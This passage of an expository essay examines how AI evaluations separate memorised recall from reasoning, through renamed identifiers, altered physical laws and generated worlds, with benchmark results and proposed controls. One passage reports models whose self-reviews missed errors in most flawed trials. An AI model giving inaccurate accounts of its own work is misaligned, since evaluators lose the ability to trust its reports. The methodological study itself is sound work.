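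The evidence that renaming removed *useful* memory is weaker still, because the intervals for both differences in differences, 3.6 and 3.3 points, include zero. The researchers got a clearer result from a more sensitive measure, the probability each Qwen copy assigned to the reference specification, word by word. Training on a task raised this measure by 0.34 with the original names and by 0.18 with random ones, and the gain was smaller with random names on all 110 tasks they measured. So renaming did weaken the memory, but there were so few correct answers that the effect was hard to see in the scores.

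### Physics episodes that never happened

Much larger drops can also mislead. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test of a 20-billion-parameter open model on episodes from the history of physics. The model had to say which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the existing theory. In one episode, the rival explanations for why distant supernovae look faint were dark energy and grey dust. Each episode was presented with its real names, with every name replaced, and with the names replaced and the supporting statistics removed. The model answered 12 times in each condition, and guessing would give 50%.

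| Episode | Real names (%) | Renamed (%) | Renamed, no statistics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67 | 42 | 50 |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100 | 50 | 42 |
| Two constructed controls | 83 | 25 | 38 |
| All five | 87 | 48 | 53 |

The drop in the overall score from 87% to about chance looks like strong evidence of recall, and the study concludes that the model behaved as though it was recalling the episodes rather than judging them.

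The two constructed controls count against this conclusion. The researchers made them up, so the model had no history to remember. Yet accuracy on the controls fell from 83% to 25%, while the average for the three real episodes fell from 89% to 64%. If recall explained the drop, accuracy should have fallen on the real episodes and held steady on the controls.

The names must have helped with the controls in some other way. Perhaps familiar physical terms made the explanations easier to follow, or made it easier to tell which one was the reinterpretation. A score of 25% is well below chance, so something in the renamed wording may have suggested the wrong answer. With only two controls, it is hard to say more. The overall result is limited in the same way, because its 60 trials per condition come from just five episodes.

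The model may still have recalled the quasicrystal story, but its lower score after renaming is poor evidence that it did, because renaming also lowers scores where there is nothing to recall.

### The choice of new names

If scores dropped after renaming only because the model could no longer recall memorized material, the choice of new names shouldn't matter. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, tested this with 35 games written in a formal rule language. Each model was given the rules and five rounds of moves, and had to list every fact about the resulting position. The researchers replaced names such as "cell" and "capture" with random strings, with numbered placeholders such as "term1", or with unrelated dictionary words such as "chair". The table gives the percentage of positions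 that each model got exactly right.

| Names | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4 | 59.1 | 38.9 | 13.3 |
| Random strings | 64.3 | 41.1 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| Numbered placeholders | 58.3 | 42.7 | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| Dictionary words | 52.3 | 31.3 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell 9 points when random strings replaced the original names and 21 points when dictionary words did. The games and the model's memory of them were the same in both cases, yet an evaluator who attributed the whole drop to recall would estimate recall's contribution as more than twice as large with dictionary words as with random strings.

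Renaming with dictionary words lowered all four models' scores the most, probably because the words' everyday meanings conflicted with their roles in the game. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that placeholders are easier to confuse than random strings because they look more alike. The exact scores support this only for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama, since the other two models did slightly better with placeholders than with random strings.

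All four models scored highest with random strings on a second measure, which gives partial credit. It divides the number of facts that appear in both the model's answer and the correct one by the number that appear in either. On this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.865 with the original names and 0.898 with random strings, even though random strings lowered its score on the first measure.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's loss with placeholders also grew with the length of the game, from about 9 points after one move to 18 after ten. This fits the idea that the model makes occasional mistakes tracking unfamiliar names and that these build up.

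Replacement names that made sense in context had no visible advantage over random strings when Bisharat and colleagues had Opus 4.8 invent meaningful new names for their specifications. On the 61 tasks where they could compare the two under the grader that ignores names, the model got 37.7% right with the meaningful names and 39.0% with random strings. The problem with "chair" may be that its meaning is wrong for the game.

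Wrong names can persist even when a model correctly describes what they refer to. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) took a program that draws networks by making points repel one another, renamed its repulsion setting "attraction", scrambled the code, and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to make it readable again. The model kept false names in all eight baseline runs, and in all five runs with a second program that finds routes. In 15 of 17 runs with the first program, it kept a false name in the code but described the operation correctly in a comment. For example, it might keep the name "attraction" and comment that the setting was the strength of the repulsion.

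Telling the model to check each name against the mathematics made no difference in 12 runs. Asking for a new program instead of a readable version of the old one mostly removed the false names. The model may have treated the task as recovering the original code, and the names stored in the file were the best record of that code. Guzmán Lorenzo also judged the comments alone, knowing which names were false. For a test writer, the risk is that a misleading new name can put the wrong word into an otherwise correct answer, and an instruction in the prompt may not prevent this.

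### When the old names were evidence

Some drops happen because the original names supplied information that the solver needed. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* includes a multiple-choice question about what causes a solar eclipse. When placeholders replaced "Earth" and "Sun" but not "Moon", the model switched from the right answer to a wrong one. A careful solver could still have found the answer, since only one option had the Moon blocking anything, but this required a deduction instead of recalling one familiar fact.

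The largest losses in that study came on a benchmark of questions about supplied documents, where GPT-4o mini's score fell from 80% to 32%. On a set of medical questions without such documents, its score fell only from 88% to 83%. If the lost points had come mainly from memory, scores should have fallen less on the test that provides the relevant text than on tests that depend on general knowledge.

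**Gene names.** The loss of evidence is a serious problem for the result from *GenoMorph*, in which a text-only model's accuracy at linking genetic data to disease fell from about 89% to 49% when the genes were renamed. *GenoMorph* attributes the fall to dependence on memorised associations between genes and diseases. That is plausible, since someone who knows that a mutation is in BRCA1 can often name the disease without any analysis. But the model received no DNA sequence, so the gene's name was also much of its evidence. A geneticist who learned only that "gene_1" had a mutation would struggle too. The test shows that the model needed the names, but it can't show whether the model would have ignored other evidence if given some.

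The remaining 49% is also hard to interpret, because each gene kept the same new name throughout the training and test data. A model trained on the renamed data could therefore have memorised that "gene_1" goes with a particular disease and used that link to answer test questions.

A disguise can keep the evidence needed to solve a problem. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from Linguistics Olympiad problems, which ask solvers to work out how an unfamiliar language functions from a small set of examples. Experts designed spelling changes meant to hide the language while preserving the steps of the solution. The benchmark has 1,203 questions with 6,995 parts. Models did markedly worse on the respelled versions, and the researchers concluded that the models had been using shortcuts on the originals.

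This inference is stronger than the one from *GenoMorph*, because the examples still contain what a solver needs. But the strange spelling itself could still lower scores. One way to measure that effect would be to give both versions to people who don't know the language. If they did equally well on each, the respelling probably didn't make the reasoning harder, at least for people. Another way would be to compare languages. If the drop comes from lost recall, it should be larger for a language with a lot of text online than for one with very little.

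**Company reports.** Finance researchers disguise documents to prevent look-ahead bias, in which a model "forecasts" an outcome that was already in its training data. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how much the disguise worsens forecasts when this bias isn't possible. They used transcripts of earnings calls from November 2023 to December 2024, after GPT-4o mini's training data ended. The model read each transcript and rated the chance that S&P would downgrade the company's credit rating within a year.

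With the original text, companies whose rating was one standard deviation higher were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded. With anonymised text, the figure was 4.7 or 4.9 points, depending on the method. The researchers looked for look-ahead bias in transcripts from the year before the cutoff and found no sign of it. So in this sample, anonymising weakened the forecasts without removing any bias the researchers could detect.

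Wu, Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a company that lays off 10,000 people. At a struggling retailer this suggests deeper trouble, but at a profitable technology company it may suggest good cost control. With the name and the number gone, the two announcements read the same. The researchers also had the model rate ten kinds of credit risk and quote its evidence for each. They attribute about 41% of the loss to quotations that changed or disappeared, and the other 59% to passages that the model still quoted but judged differently.

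Part of this loss would help a test of reasoning. A model may know from training, rather than from the transcript, that a retailer is struggling, and a test writer who wants to exclude recall would want to exclude that too. Losing the sums and dates does not help in this way, because they were in the document. A disguise that changed only the names would have kept them.

The two methods weakened the forecasts by about the same amount, although one hid the companies' identities much better. The simpler method, which only replaced names and figures with labels, left 67% of the companies identifiable to GPT-4o mini. The more thorough method, which also rewrote the text if the company was still recognisable, left 9% identifiable.

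### When the score does not fall

Inferring from an unchanged score that a model reasoned is just as risky. It may have reasoned from the evidence both times, or it may have recognised the original after renaming and kept using recall. In the physics test, accuracy on relativity stayed at 100% under both disguises. *Null Controls* suggests that the model recognised the expression (1 − *v*²)<sup>−1/2</sup>, which is distinctive whatever letters are used. Someone who judged reasoning only by the drop in score would conclude that the model reasoned best on relativity.

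The same question applies to *GenoMorph*'s own system, which also reads DNA. Its accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 94.8% after renaming, and the study takes this as evidence that the system reasons from the sequence. But the renaming left the DNA unchanged, and a stretch of DNA can identify a gene as surely as its name. The system might instead have recognised the gene and recalled the disease, or it might have learned the new names during training, as the text-only model could have. All three explanations predict a small drop.

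A score can also hold steady because two effects cancel out. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, four of the five models in the anonymisation study did better with names hidden. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 70% to 78%, perhaps because the names had prompted false associations. One model in the molecular blinding study showed a similar gain. Gains like these could hide a loss of useful recall on the same test.

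Finally, if a model rarely solves the original tasks, its score has little room to fall after renaming. GPT-5 got 10.9% of the TLA+ tasks right with either set of names under the grader that ignores names. That is weak evidence about how renaming would affect it on tasks it can usually do.

### Controls that make a drop interpretable

An evaluator can fix the grader first, because it is the easiest source of error to remove. The grader should judge what an answer means or does, or the question should state every name the answer must contain. The evaluator can check whether the grader tells right from wrong by running it on correct answers with changed names and on plausible wrong answers.

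The next check is whether the renamed problem still contains enough evidence to reach the answer. If a calculation decides the answer, the evaluator can repeat it on the renamed data. For other problems, a human expert who has never seen the original can try the renamed version. It also helps to measure the no-data baseline with both sets of names, as Zhang and Li did in their gene-name experiment.

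To separate recall from the cost of new names, the evaluator needs problems that the model cannot remember. For a model whose training data is secret, these could be problems written after its training ended. The evaluator renames both the old problems and the new ones, then subtracts:

recall removed ≈ drop on old problems − drop on new problems

This subtraction works only if renaming would lower both scores by the same number of points when recall plays no part. Bisharat and colleagues could expect that because they had divided their tasks at random, but old and new problems may differ in difficulty. Suppose unfamiliar names make a model fail one in ten of the problems it would otherwise solve. Its score then drops 9 points on a set where it scored 90%, and 2 points on a set where it scored 20%. The subtraction would attribute the 7-point difference to recall, even though recall played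 no part. The evaluator should therefore match the two sets for difficulty, length and number of names.

Testing several sets of new names directly measures how much the choice of names affects the score. Random strings lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 9 points and dictionary words lowered it by 21, so a claim about recall shouldn't rest on either figure alone. An identification probe on the renamed items can help show whether the model still recognises them, which matters most when renaming has barely changed the score.

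These comparisons need more tasks than a simple test score does, because each subtraction adds uncertainty. For Gemma, the difference in differences was 3.6 points, give or take about 4.5, on 90 tasks. If that were the true effect, an evaluator would need roughly 300 similar tasks for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from zero. The benchmark that Bisharat and colleagues used has only 146 system specifications with working checks, and 111 of them still passed after renaming.

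## Worlds whose laws differ from the real ones

Renaming leaves the right answer unchanged, so a model that recognizes the science behind the new names and recalls the answer still gets full marks. In a world with a changed law, the recalled answer is wrong, and an evaluator who knows the real law can work out that wrong answer in advance. Reversing the evidence in a data file relies on the same idea but changes only one set of results, whereas a changed law governs every experiment a solver could run.

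### Gravity with a different exponent

NewtonBench, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2026, is a benchmark of altered versions of well-known physical laws. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, give an example from it. Newton's law of gravitation is

F = Gm<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub>/r²

and the altered law is

F = G′m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub>/r<sup>1.5</sup>

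When the distance r doubles, the force falls by a factor of 2² = 4 under Newton's law and by a factor of 2<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 2.83, under the altered law. If the force starts at 100 units, a solver that recalls Newton's law answers 25, and one that applies the altered law answers 35.4. An answer of 50 fits neither law, so the evaluator can count it as some other mistake. The question is a conflict item, meaning that recall and the supplied evidence lead to different answers.

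A solver that has to discover the law also needs measurements that distinguish the two laws. One measurement isn't enough, because the solver doesn't know G′ and can choose a value that makes either law fit. Changing the masses doesn't help, since the force doubles under both laws when one mass doubles. The solver has to change the distance, preferably by a lot.

| Distance | Force if it falls as r² | Force if it falls as r<sup>1.5</sup> | Second force divided by first |
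|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 82.6 | 86.7 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 25 | 35.4 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 12.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

If each measurement may be off by 5%, forces at distances 1 and 1.1 are too close to determine the exponent, but forces at 1 and 10 make it clear. The solver can also calculate the exponent directly, as ln(F<sub>1</sub>/F<sub>2</sub>)/ln(r<sub>2</sub>/r<sub>1</sub>). For forces of 100 and 35.4 at distances 1 and 2, this gives 1.5.

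A task description that lists the unit of G′ reveals the exponent in the altered formula before the solver has measured anything. For that formula to give a force in newtons, G′ must be in N·m<sup>1.5</sup>/kg² instead of the usual N·m²/kg².

NewtonBench has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, and agents investigate them by running simulated experiments. According to the summary in *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), leading models solved about 30% of the complex tasks, and even slight noise in the measurements halved their performance. The real law is the wrong answer in these tasks, so the successes must have depended on the measurements, and it makes sense that noise hurt them. When an agent failed, it may have fallen back on the real law, or it may have given that law up and not found the replacement. To distinguish these cases, an evaluator would have to count the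 wrong answers that matched the real law.

### A new term in a published formula

Huang and colleagues directly measured which laws their models already knew. Their benchmark, SciLaws-Bench, appeared in September 2026 and has 118 problems from current research in six disciplines, drawing on 381 papers and about eight million data points. Each problem comes in two versions. In SciLaws-Real, the model receives real data and tries to find a formula that predicts better than the best published one. In SciLaws-Parallel, it investigates a simulator that follows an altered version of a published formula.

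To create the altered formulas, several AI agents proposed changes to each published formula. The researchers screened out candidates that fitted the real data poorly or broke known scientific constraints, and a judge then chose among the rest for simplicity and plausibility. For example, one formula for how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake gained a term for the energy that rock absorbs as the waves travel. The simulator takes its constants from the real data and adds noise with the same pattern as the scatter in that data, scaled down where it would otherwise hide the law.

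An agent starts with no observations. It can run up to ten batches of experiments and analyse the results in Python, and it has 30 turns to submit a formula. Its general instructions are to recover the simulator's "mechanism structure", with no mention that the law differs from the published one.

GPT-5.4-mini then compared the submission with the hidden law and gave it one of five scores:

- 0 for an invalid or unrelated formula
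- 0.25 for the relevant variables or the general trend
- 0.5 for the published form
- 0.75 for the published form with most of the added terms
- 1 for the complete altered law

On a sample of 135 submissions, this judge gave the same score as a panel of five experts 67% of the time and was within one level of the panel's score 98.5% of the time. The scores are therefore sound on average, although the judge may not always distinguish a 0.75 from a 1.

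Huang and colleagues also ran a recall audit to test which published formulas the models could write down before seeing any data. Each of the fourteen models received the name, unit, description and typical range of every variable, and tried five times to write the standard formula from its own knowledge. The researchers counted the formula as recalled if at least three attempts had the same structure as the best published one, whatever the values of the constants.

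All fourteen models recalled the same 11 of the 118 formulas, only some models recalled another 61, and no model recalled the remaining 46. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most, at 44%, and GPT-4o-mini the fewest, at 15%. To check the method, the researchers ran the same audit on the much better-known equations from Feynman's lectures. Ten OpenAI models recalled 59% of those on average, compared with 28% of the formulas in SciLaws-Bench.

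The agents recovered at least the published form in 92% of runs on formulas that every model could recall, and in 61% of runs on formulas that no model could recall. The recovery rate for the full altered law stayed between 12% and 13% whether all, some or none of the models could recall the published formula. It varied much more between models, from 0% for GPT-4o-mini to 42% for GPT-6. GPT-6 also recovered 39% of the altered laws whose published form no model could recall.

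The starkest case was the Beer–Lambert law, which relates how much light a solution absorbs to its concentration and the distance the light travels through it. All fourteen models recovered the published form, but none found the complete altered law.

### What the SciLaws results show

The scoring gives credit for recall, so a solver that ignored every measurement and wrote down the correct published formula each time would score 50%. Eight of the fourteen models scored 50% or less, and GPT-6 led with 72%. No model can recall all the published formulas, but Claude Opus 5.5 could have earned roughly 22 of its 59 points from the ones it recalled in the audit. This is only an estimate, because the altered law may not start from the same published formula that the audit used. To measure reasoning, an evaluator could score only the terms added to the published formula.

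The partial credit arises because candidates for the altered laws had to fit the real data and respect known constraints, so most of the real law remained useful. In the gravity example, the recalled law contradicts the measurements, but in SciLaws-Parallel a recalled formula is more often incomplete than false. Its predictions may be close enough that an agent stops looking for a better one.

The fall from 92% to 61% suggests that recall helped the agents find the published form. Some of the difference may instead arise because formulas that every model knows tend to be famous, and famous formulas are often simple and easy to find from data. The 61% also shows that agents often found a published form they could not write down beforehand, either by working it out or because the data prompted them to recall it.

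The results don't settle whether memory stopped the agents from finding the new terms. Agents recovered altered laws at the same rate whether or not they knew the published form, which suggests that memory did not interfere. But knowing the published form also gives an agent a head start, which could have offset any interference. Among runs that reached at least the published form, about 14% went on to find the full law when every model knew the formula, compared with about 20% when none did. Interference could explain this difference. A simpler possibility is that only the more capable agents reached the published form of an unfamiliar formula, and those agents were also better at finding the remaining terms.

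The results on real data are ambiguous in the same way. When every model could recall the best published formula, the agents beat it in 12% of cases and roughly matched it in 49%. When no model could recall it, they beat it in 36% and matched it in 16%. The agents may have stopped searching once they had a familiar formula, or there may have been less room to improve on the famous formulas because scientists have had longer to refine them.

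The agents' failure on Beer–Lambert is just as hard to explain. They may have recognised the law and stopped there, or they may have looked for a further term and missed it. To find out, an evaluator could run the same simulator with a description that doesn't suggest light or chemistry. If the agents found the extra term more often, recognising the law had been hindering them. If they still missed it, the term was probably just hard to detect.

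### The same task with the real law and an altered one

*SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compared original and altered laws more directly, using 20 historical tasks that cover laws such as Ohm's and Coulomb's. Each task has an original and an altered version with the same inputs, ranges and measurements. The researchers checked that each version's equation failed to predict the other version's results, so a model could not pass the altered version by recalling the real law.

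For small swings, the period of a real pendulum doesn't depend on the mass of the bob. One of the benchmark's alterations makes the period grow with the fourth root of the mass, so a bob 16 times as heavy takes twice as long to swing. Another makes the force between electric charges fall as 1/r instead of 1/r². For each law, the benchmark also lists a power transformation and an interaction between two inputs, apparently applied on top of the first change. The resulting law may therefore be both less familiar and more complicated than the original.

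Zhao and colleagues varied how much help the agent received. In the *identification* setting, the agent gets a formula that contains both laws:

(1 − s) × original + s × altered

The true value of s is always 0 or 1, and the agent has to work out which. In the *discovery* setting, agents got no candidate formula. Some saw no observations, some saw four that the researchers chose, and others could choose their own experiments. The instructions state that the world "may differ from familiar laws".

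A run passes the looser of two standards if all its predictions on hidden inputs are within a set tolerance. The table shows the percentage of historical tasks passed under this standard, with three runs per task.

| Model | Candidates given, original law | Candidates given, altered law | No candidates, original law | No candidates, altered law | No candidates, altered law, own experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
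| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 95 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 | 18 | 63 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95 | 45 | 92 | 15 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 97 | 58 | 87 | 17 | 7 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 87 | 40 | 78 | 10 | 3 |

The first four columns of results are for agents that saw four observations. When the altered law was among the candidates, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol chose it every time instead of defaulting to the real law. Without candidates, both passed only about a fifth of the altered tasks, but GPT-6 Astra passed 95% once it could choose its own experiments and run an unlimited number of them. Its earlier failures seem to come mainly from a lack of evidence.

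The weaker models look more like cases of interference. When GPT-5.6 Luna was given both laws and four observations, it didn't have to invent a formula, and it passed 95% of the original tasks and 45% of the altered ones. With no observations, it passed 87% of the original tasks and only 2% of the altered ones, so the familiar law was clearly its default. Four observations often weren't enough to make it choose the altered law. However, Luna might have tried to work out s from the numbers, made a mistake, and fallen back on the familiar law. Testing it with two equally unfamiliar laws would help to distinguish a bias toward the familiar law from poor analysis.

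The stricter standard also requires the agent to recover the exact expression. When GPT-6 Astra chose its own experiments without candidates, it met this standard on 63% of the original tasks but in only one of 60 runs on the altered ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that familiar laws hinder the learning of altered ones, but this explains the result poorly, because an agent that kept using Coulomb's law could not have predicted the altered forces so accurately. The researchers also observe that powerful models tend to fit the data with polynomials, which can predict well without having the right form.

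A more likely explanation is that memory helped with the original laws. An agent that recognises Coulomb's law can write down the exact expression, while one that faces an unfamiliar law has to find it from the numbers. On laws from newly published papers, which it was much less likely to know, GPT-6 Astra recovered 19% of the original expressions and 17% of the altered ones. The new and historical laws were altered in different ways, so this comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that the altered historical laws were harder mostly because recall no longer helped, and less because recall obstructed the search.

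### Worlds that are stranger still

In DiscoverPhysics, Wiemann and colleagues went further from ordinary physics. An agent explores one of 22 simulated worlds by placing particles, choosing their starting speeds and charges, and recording how they move. In some worlds, the force fades unusually quickly with distance or changes over time. Others contain invisible particles or extra dimensions. The measurements include 5% noise, and the opening prompt includes a warning that the laws "may differ from those in our own" universe.

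After several rounds of experiments, the agent submits a written explanation and a program that predicts the particles' motion. It passes a world if its prediction error is below 10% and a judge model scores its explanation at least 0.9 out of 1. The explanation requirement catches formulas that fit the data without capturing how the world works.

The best of the eleven models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 26% of the worlds in a single attempt, and 50% when one success in five attempts was enough. GPT-5.5 passed 22% and 36%. It made the most accurate predictions, but its explanations improved little with further experiments. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that it settled on a law early and then adjusted the constants instead of rethinking the law.

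They attribute most failures to too little experimentation. In one failed run, the agent measured at too few moments to notice that the force varied with time. The strongest models also struggled with hidden causes, such as invisible particles. Even a solver with no memory of real physics would face these difficulties. The benchmark has no version of each world that follows ordinary laws, so it can't measure how much remembering real physics added to them.

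Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, replaced the particle data with plain descriptions of what a careful observer would see in three worlds. In the first, force is proportional to speed (F = mv) instead of acceleration (F = ma), so a block moves at full speed the moment someone pulls it and stops when they let go. The second follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier things fall faster and each substance moves toward its natural place. The only new rule in the third, Decay World, is that every directly measurable quantity in a closed system loses 1% of its value each second.

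Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each tried every world five times. A model had to infer the rules, write them in a usable form, make predictions from them and review its own work. Each stage ran in a new session that carried over only the text of earlier answers. Zhang banned words such as "acceleration" and "friction" to make it harder for models to bring in standard physics. Two language models judged the answers, and Zhang audited cases where they disagreed too often.

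The models passed 6 of 15 trials in the F = mv world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's world and none in Decay World. In the F = mv world, Gemini failed to infer the new rules in four of its five trials because it reverted to F = ma. GPT-5.5 inferred the right rules every time but failed three trials because its list of rules was redundant or badly organised, so those failures aren't evidence about recall.

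Decay World shows how useful a recognisable wrong answer can be. Suppose a weight on a spring swings 10 cm to either side, and the swing shrinks by 1% a second. After 100 seconds, it is about 3.7 cm. A solver that assumes the spring's energy shrinks by 1% a second gets about 6.1 cm instead, because in ordinary physics the energy is proportional to the square of the swing. The swing gets smaller in both answers, so the mistake can be detected only from the number.

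In Decay World, none of the 60 numerical predictions got the direction of a change wrong, but 23 got its size wrong. Zhang traces these errors to relations from standard physics, most often the assumption that energy was the decaying quantity. The models had apparently accepted the new rule but reverted to ordinary physics when they calculated. Across the three worlds, when a trial contained an error, the model's review reported no error at least two-thirds of the time. The pass rates are imprecise because each model had only five trials in each world, but an evaluator should not rely on a model to report that real physics has affected its answer.

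### Whether an altered world makes sense

Physical laws depend on one another, so a changed law may contradict others that the test writer left alone. When it does, the problem has no clear right answer, and an evaluator may mistake a solver's sensible objection for a failure to reason.

Taken literally, Decay World's rule has this problem. If the radius of an orbit shrinks by 1% a second, the area inside it shrinks by about 2%, so the radius and the area can't both obey the rule. The conflict is worse for a spinning top. When its rate of rotation falls by 1%, the time it takes to turn once rises by about 1%, even though that time can be measured directly with a stopwatch. Temperature is also ambiguous, because a 1% loss for water at 80°C is 0.8 degrees on the Celsius scale and about 3.5 on the Kelvin scale. Some of the 23 wrong predictions may therefore have been reasonable attempts to decide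 which quantity was decaying.

Altering the law of gravity also changes orbital periods. Under Newton's law, a planet twice as far from the Sun takes about 2.83 times as long to complete a circular orbit. If gravity is instead proportional to 1/r<sup>1.5</sup>, it takes about 2.38 times as long, so a test that altered gravity but supplied real planetary data would contradict itself. Newton's proof that a uniform sphere attracts as if all its mass were at its centre also fails under the altered law, so the force between two nearby planets no longer depends simply on the distance between their centres.

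Tests can still use altered laws if they are constructed carefully. A test writer can define the world narrowly, for instance as point masses with nothing else acting on them, and ask only about quantities that the new law determines. Generating all the data from one simulator also prevents the measurements from contradicting one another. Zhao and colleagues state the conditions under which each historical law applies and, when they change a variable, update every equation that uses it. For Decay World, the test writer would only need to list the quantities that decay, and the rest would follow from them.

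The constraints that kept Huang and colleagues' altered laws plausible also left the published formulas useful to a model that remembers them. A more radical change makes recall less useful, but it also affects more of the surrounding physics, and the test writer has to work out those effects.

### Reasoning and the willingness to disbelieve

A conflict item also tests whether a model will set aside the law it learned in training. A model might be able to reason correctly from the new law but still give the familiar answer, because it gives more weight to its prior knowledge than to the test.

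Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, measured this effect in logic problems. For example, if all pigs are birds and all birds can fly, then all pigs can fly. The argument is valid even though its conclusion is absurd. The researchers tested eleven models on six datasets, including one they built so that believable and unbelievable arguments had the same logical forms. The models were right 72% of the time when the content agreed with common knowledge and 58% when it conflicted, even though they were instructed to reason only from the premises.

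Longer chains of deduction did not noticeably widen the gap, which suggests the models weren't simply losing track of the argument. The form of the argument mattered more. On two forms involving negation, the gap was over 30 percentage points.

Joishy and colleagues then asked the model, before it solved a problem, whether a key statement was believable in the real world. This cut the average gap from 14 points to 7 and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. Asking for both judgements in a single prompt did not help. If a model does better after acknowledging the conflict, it must have had some logical ability that its original score did not reflect.

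That study tested older models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, so the size of the gap may have changed. SciGame suggests that the strongest recent models have largely overcome the problem when the alternatives are explicit. GPT-6 Astra always chose the altered law when four observations supported it, though weaker models often did not.

One reply to the objection is that scientists need this ability too. A researcher whose results contradict a textbook has to work out what those results would imply if they were correct. Prior knowledge can justify doubting a strange result in real data, but it is a much weaker reason for doubt when the model has been told in the prompt that the laws may differ.

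Most new research doesn't overturn known laws. A model that keeps applying Newton's laws when a problem changes them may still reason well about problems where its training doesn't strongly favor an answer. A low score on test items that contradict known laws would then understate how much the model could contribute to new research.

An evaluator can measure the two abilities separately by adding a neutral version of each item. For the law of gravity, one version could use the real exponent and another an altered one. The neutral version could apply the altered exponent to an unnamed force between invented objects, so that the solver has no strong expectation about it. All three would need similar numbers and equally clear measurements.

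Suppose a model solves 90% of the items that agree with real physics, 70% of the neutral ones and 50% of the conflicting ones. Recall then raised its score by about 20 points where it was right and lowered it by about 20 where it was wrong. Joishy and colleagues compared only the agreeing and conflicting items, so their 14-point gap combines both effects. The neutral score would be the best estimate of how well the model reasons without help or interference from memory, provided that the model doesn't recognise the unnamed force as gravity.

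## Generated worlds and the knowledge that still carries over

In a changed-law world, a model can still use whatever parts of the real law were left intact. A generated world has no real original to recall, but the model can still use general knowledge of how such systems tend to behave, and the world's designer can also build real science into it.

### How a program draws an organism

A program generates the synthetic organisms in *LUCA* from three inputs: the number of genes, a difficulty level, and a seed (a number that fixes every random choice). The same inputs always produce the same organism.

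For an organism with 20 genes at medium difficulty, the program sorts the genes into four groups and decides at random which genes affect which, with a 40% chance of a link within a group and an 8% chance between groups. About 30% of the links make the target gene less active, and the rest make it more active. The program then adds a few feed-forward loops, in which one gene affects another both directly and through a third, and feedback loops, in which a gene's effects come back to it. It also connects three outside signals and three observable traits. At the hardest level, a quarter of the genes are hidden, so the agent can't experiment on them even though they influence the others.

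Each gene has an activity between 0 and 1. The program updates every gene by the same rule until the network settles:

s<sub>i</sub> ← σ(β(Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>ij</sub>s<sub>j</sub> + c<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>i</sub>)) + noise

Here w<sub>ij</sub> is the strength of gene j's effect on gene i, c<sub>i</sub> is the input from any active signals, and b<sub>i</sub> is the gene's own tendency to be on or off. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) converts the total to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply that value changes with the total.

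Because of this squeezing, the effects of two interventions don't add up. Suppose β is 1 and a gene has two activators, each of which adds 2 to its input. Its activity is σ(4), or 0.98. If an agent blocks one activator, the activity falls by 0.10 to 0.88. An agent that expected blocking the second to have the same effect would predict 0.78, but the true value with both blocked is σ(0), or 0.5. LUCA's prediction questions cover pairs of interventions, and the program ensures that adding the separate effects gives a wrong answer.

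The program also checks that each organism makes a usable test. Every hidden gene must shift at least one trait, and every trait must start at 0.5 so that it can move in either direction.

The chance of generating a real network by accident is negligible. If the four groups have five genes each, there are 380 possible links, and specifying which of them exist takes about 200 bits. Renaming the 20 genes accounts for at most 61 of those bits, so the network is almost certainly not isomorphic to any in a model's training data.

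### Repairing an organism without finding the fault

In half of the main tests, the organism has a fault, either one gene stuck on or off or one signal that never stops. The agent experiments and must commit to a diagnosis before trying a repair. Otherwise, it could find a repair by trial and error and infer the fault from it.

The researchers tested seven models, all now superseded. The table gives average scores on 20 medium-difficulty organisms. The first column of results is for healthy organisms, and the other two are for faulty ones. The last row shows a program that ran no experiments, predicted 0.5 for every trait, and guessed at faults and repairs.

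| Agent | Prediction (%) | Diagnosis (%) | Repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 55 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88 | 35 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 93 | 20 | 90 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 87 | 20 | 90 |
| GPT-5.1 | 78 | 15 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67 | 25 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 67 | 8 | 10 |
| No experiments | 63 | 8 | 20 |

The prediction scores overstate how well the models predict. An intervention usually moves only one of the three traits much, so a solver that always answers 0.5 gets most of the other traits right. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o barely beat that solver. On the hardest healthy organisms, the best model scored 64% and the program without experiments scored 35%. The researchers have since fixed software problems that affected some results, so all of these figures may change.

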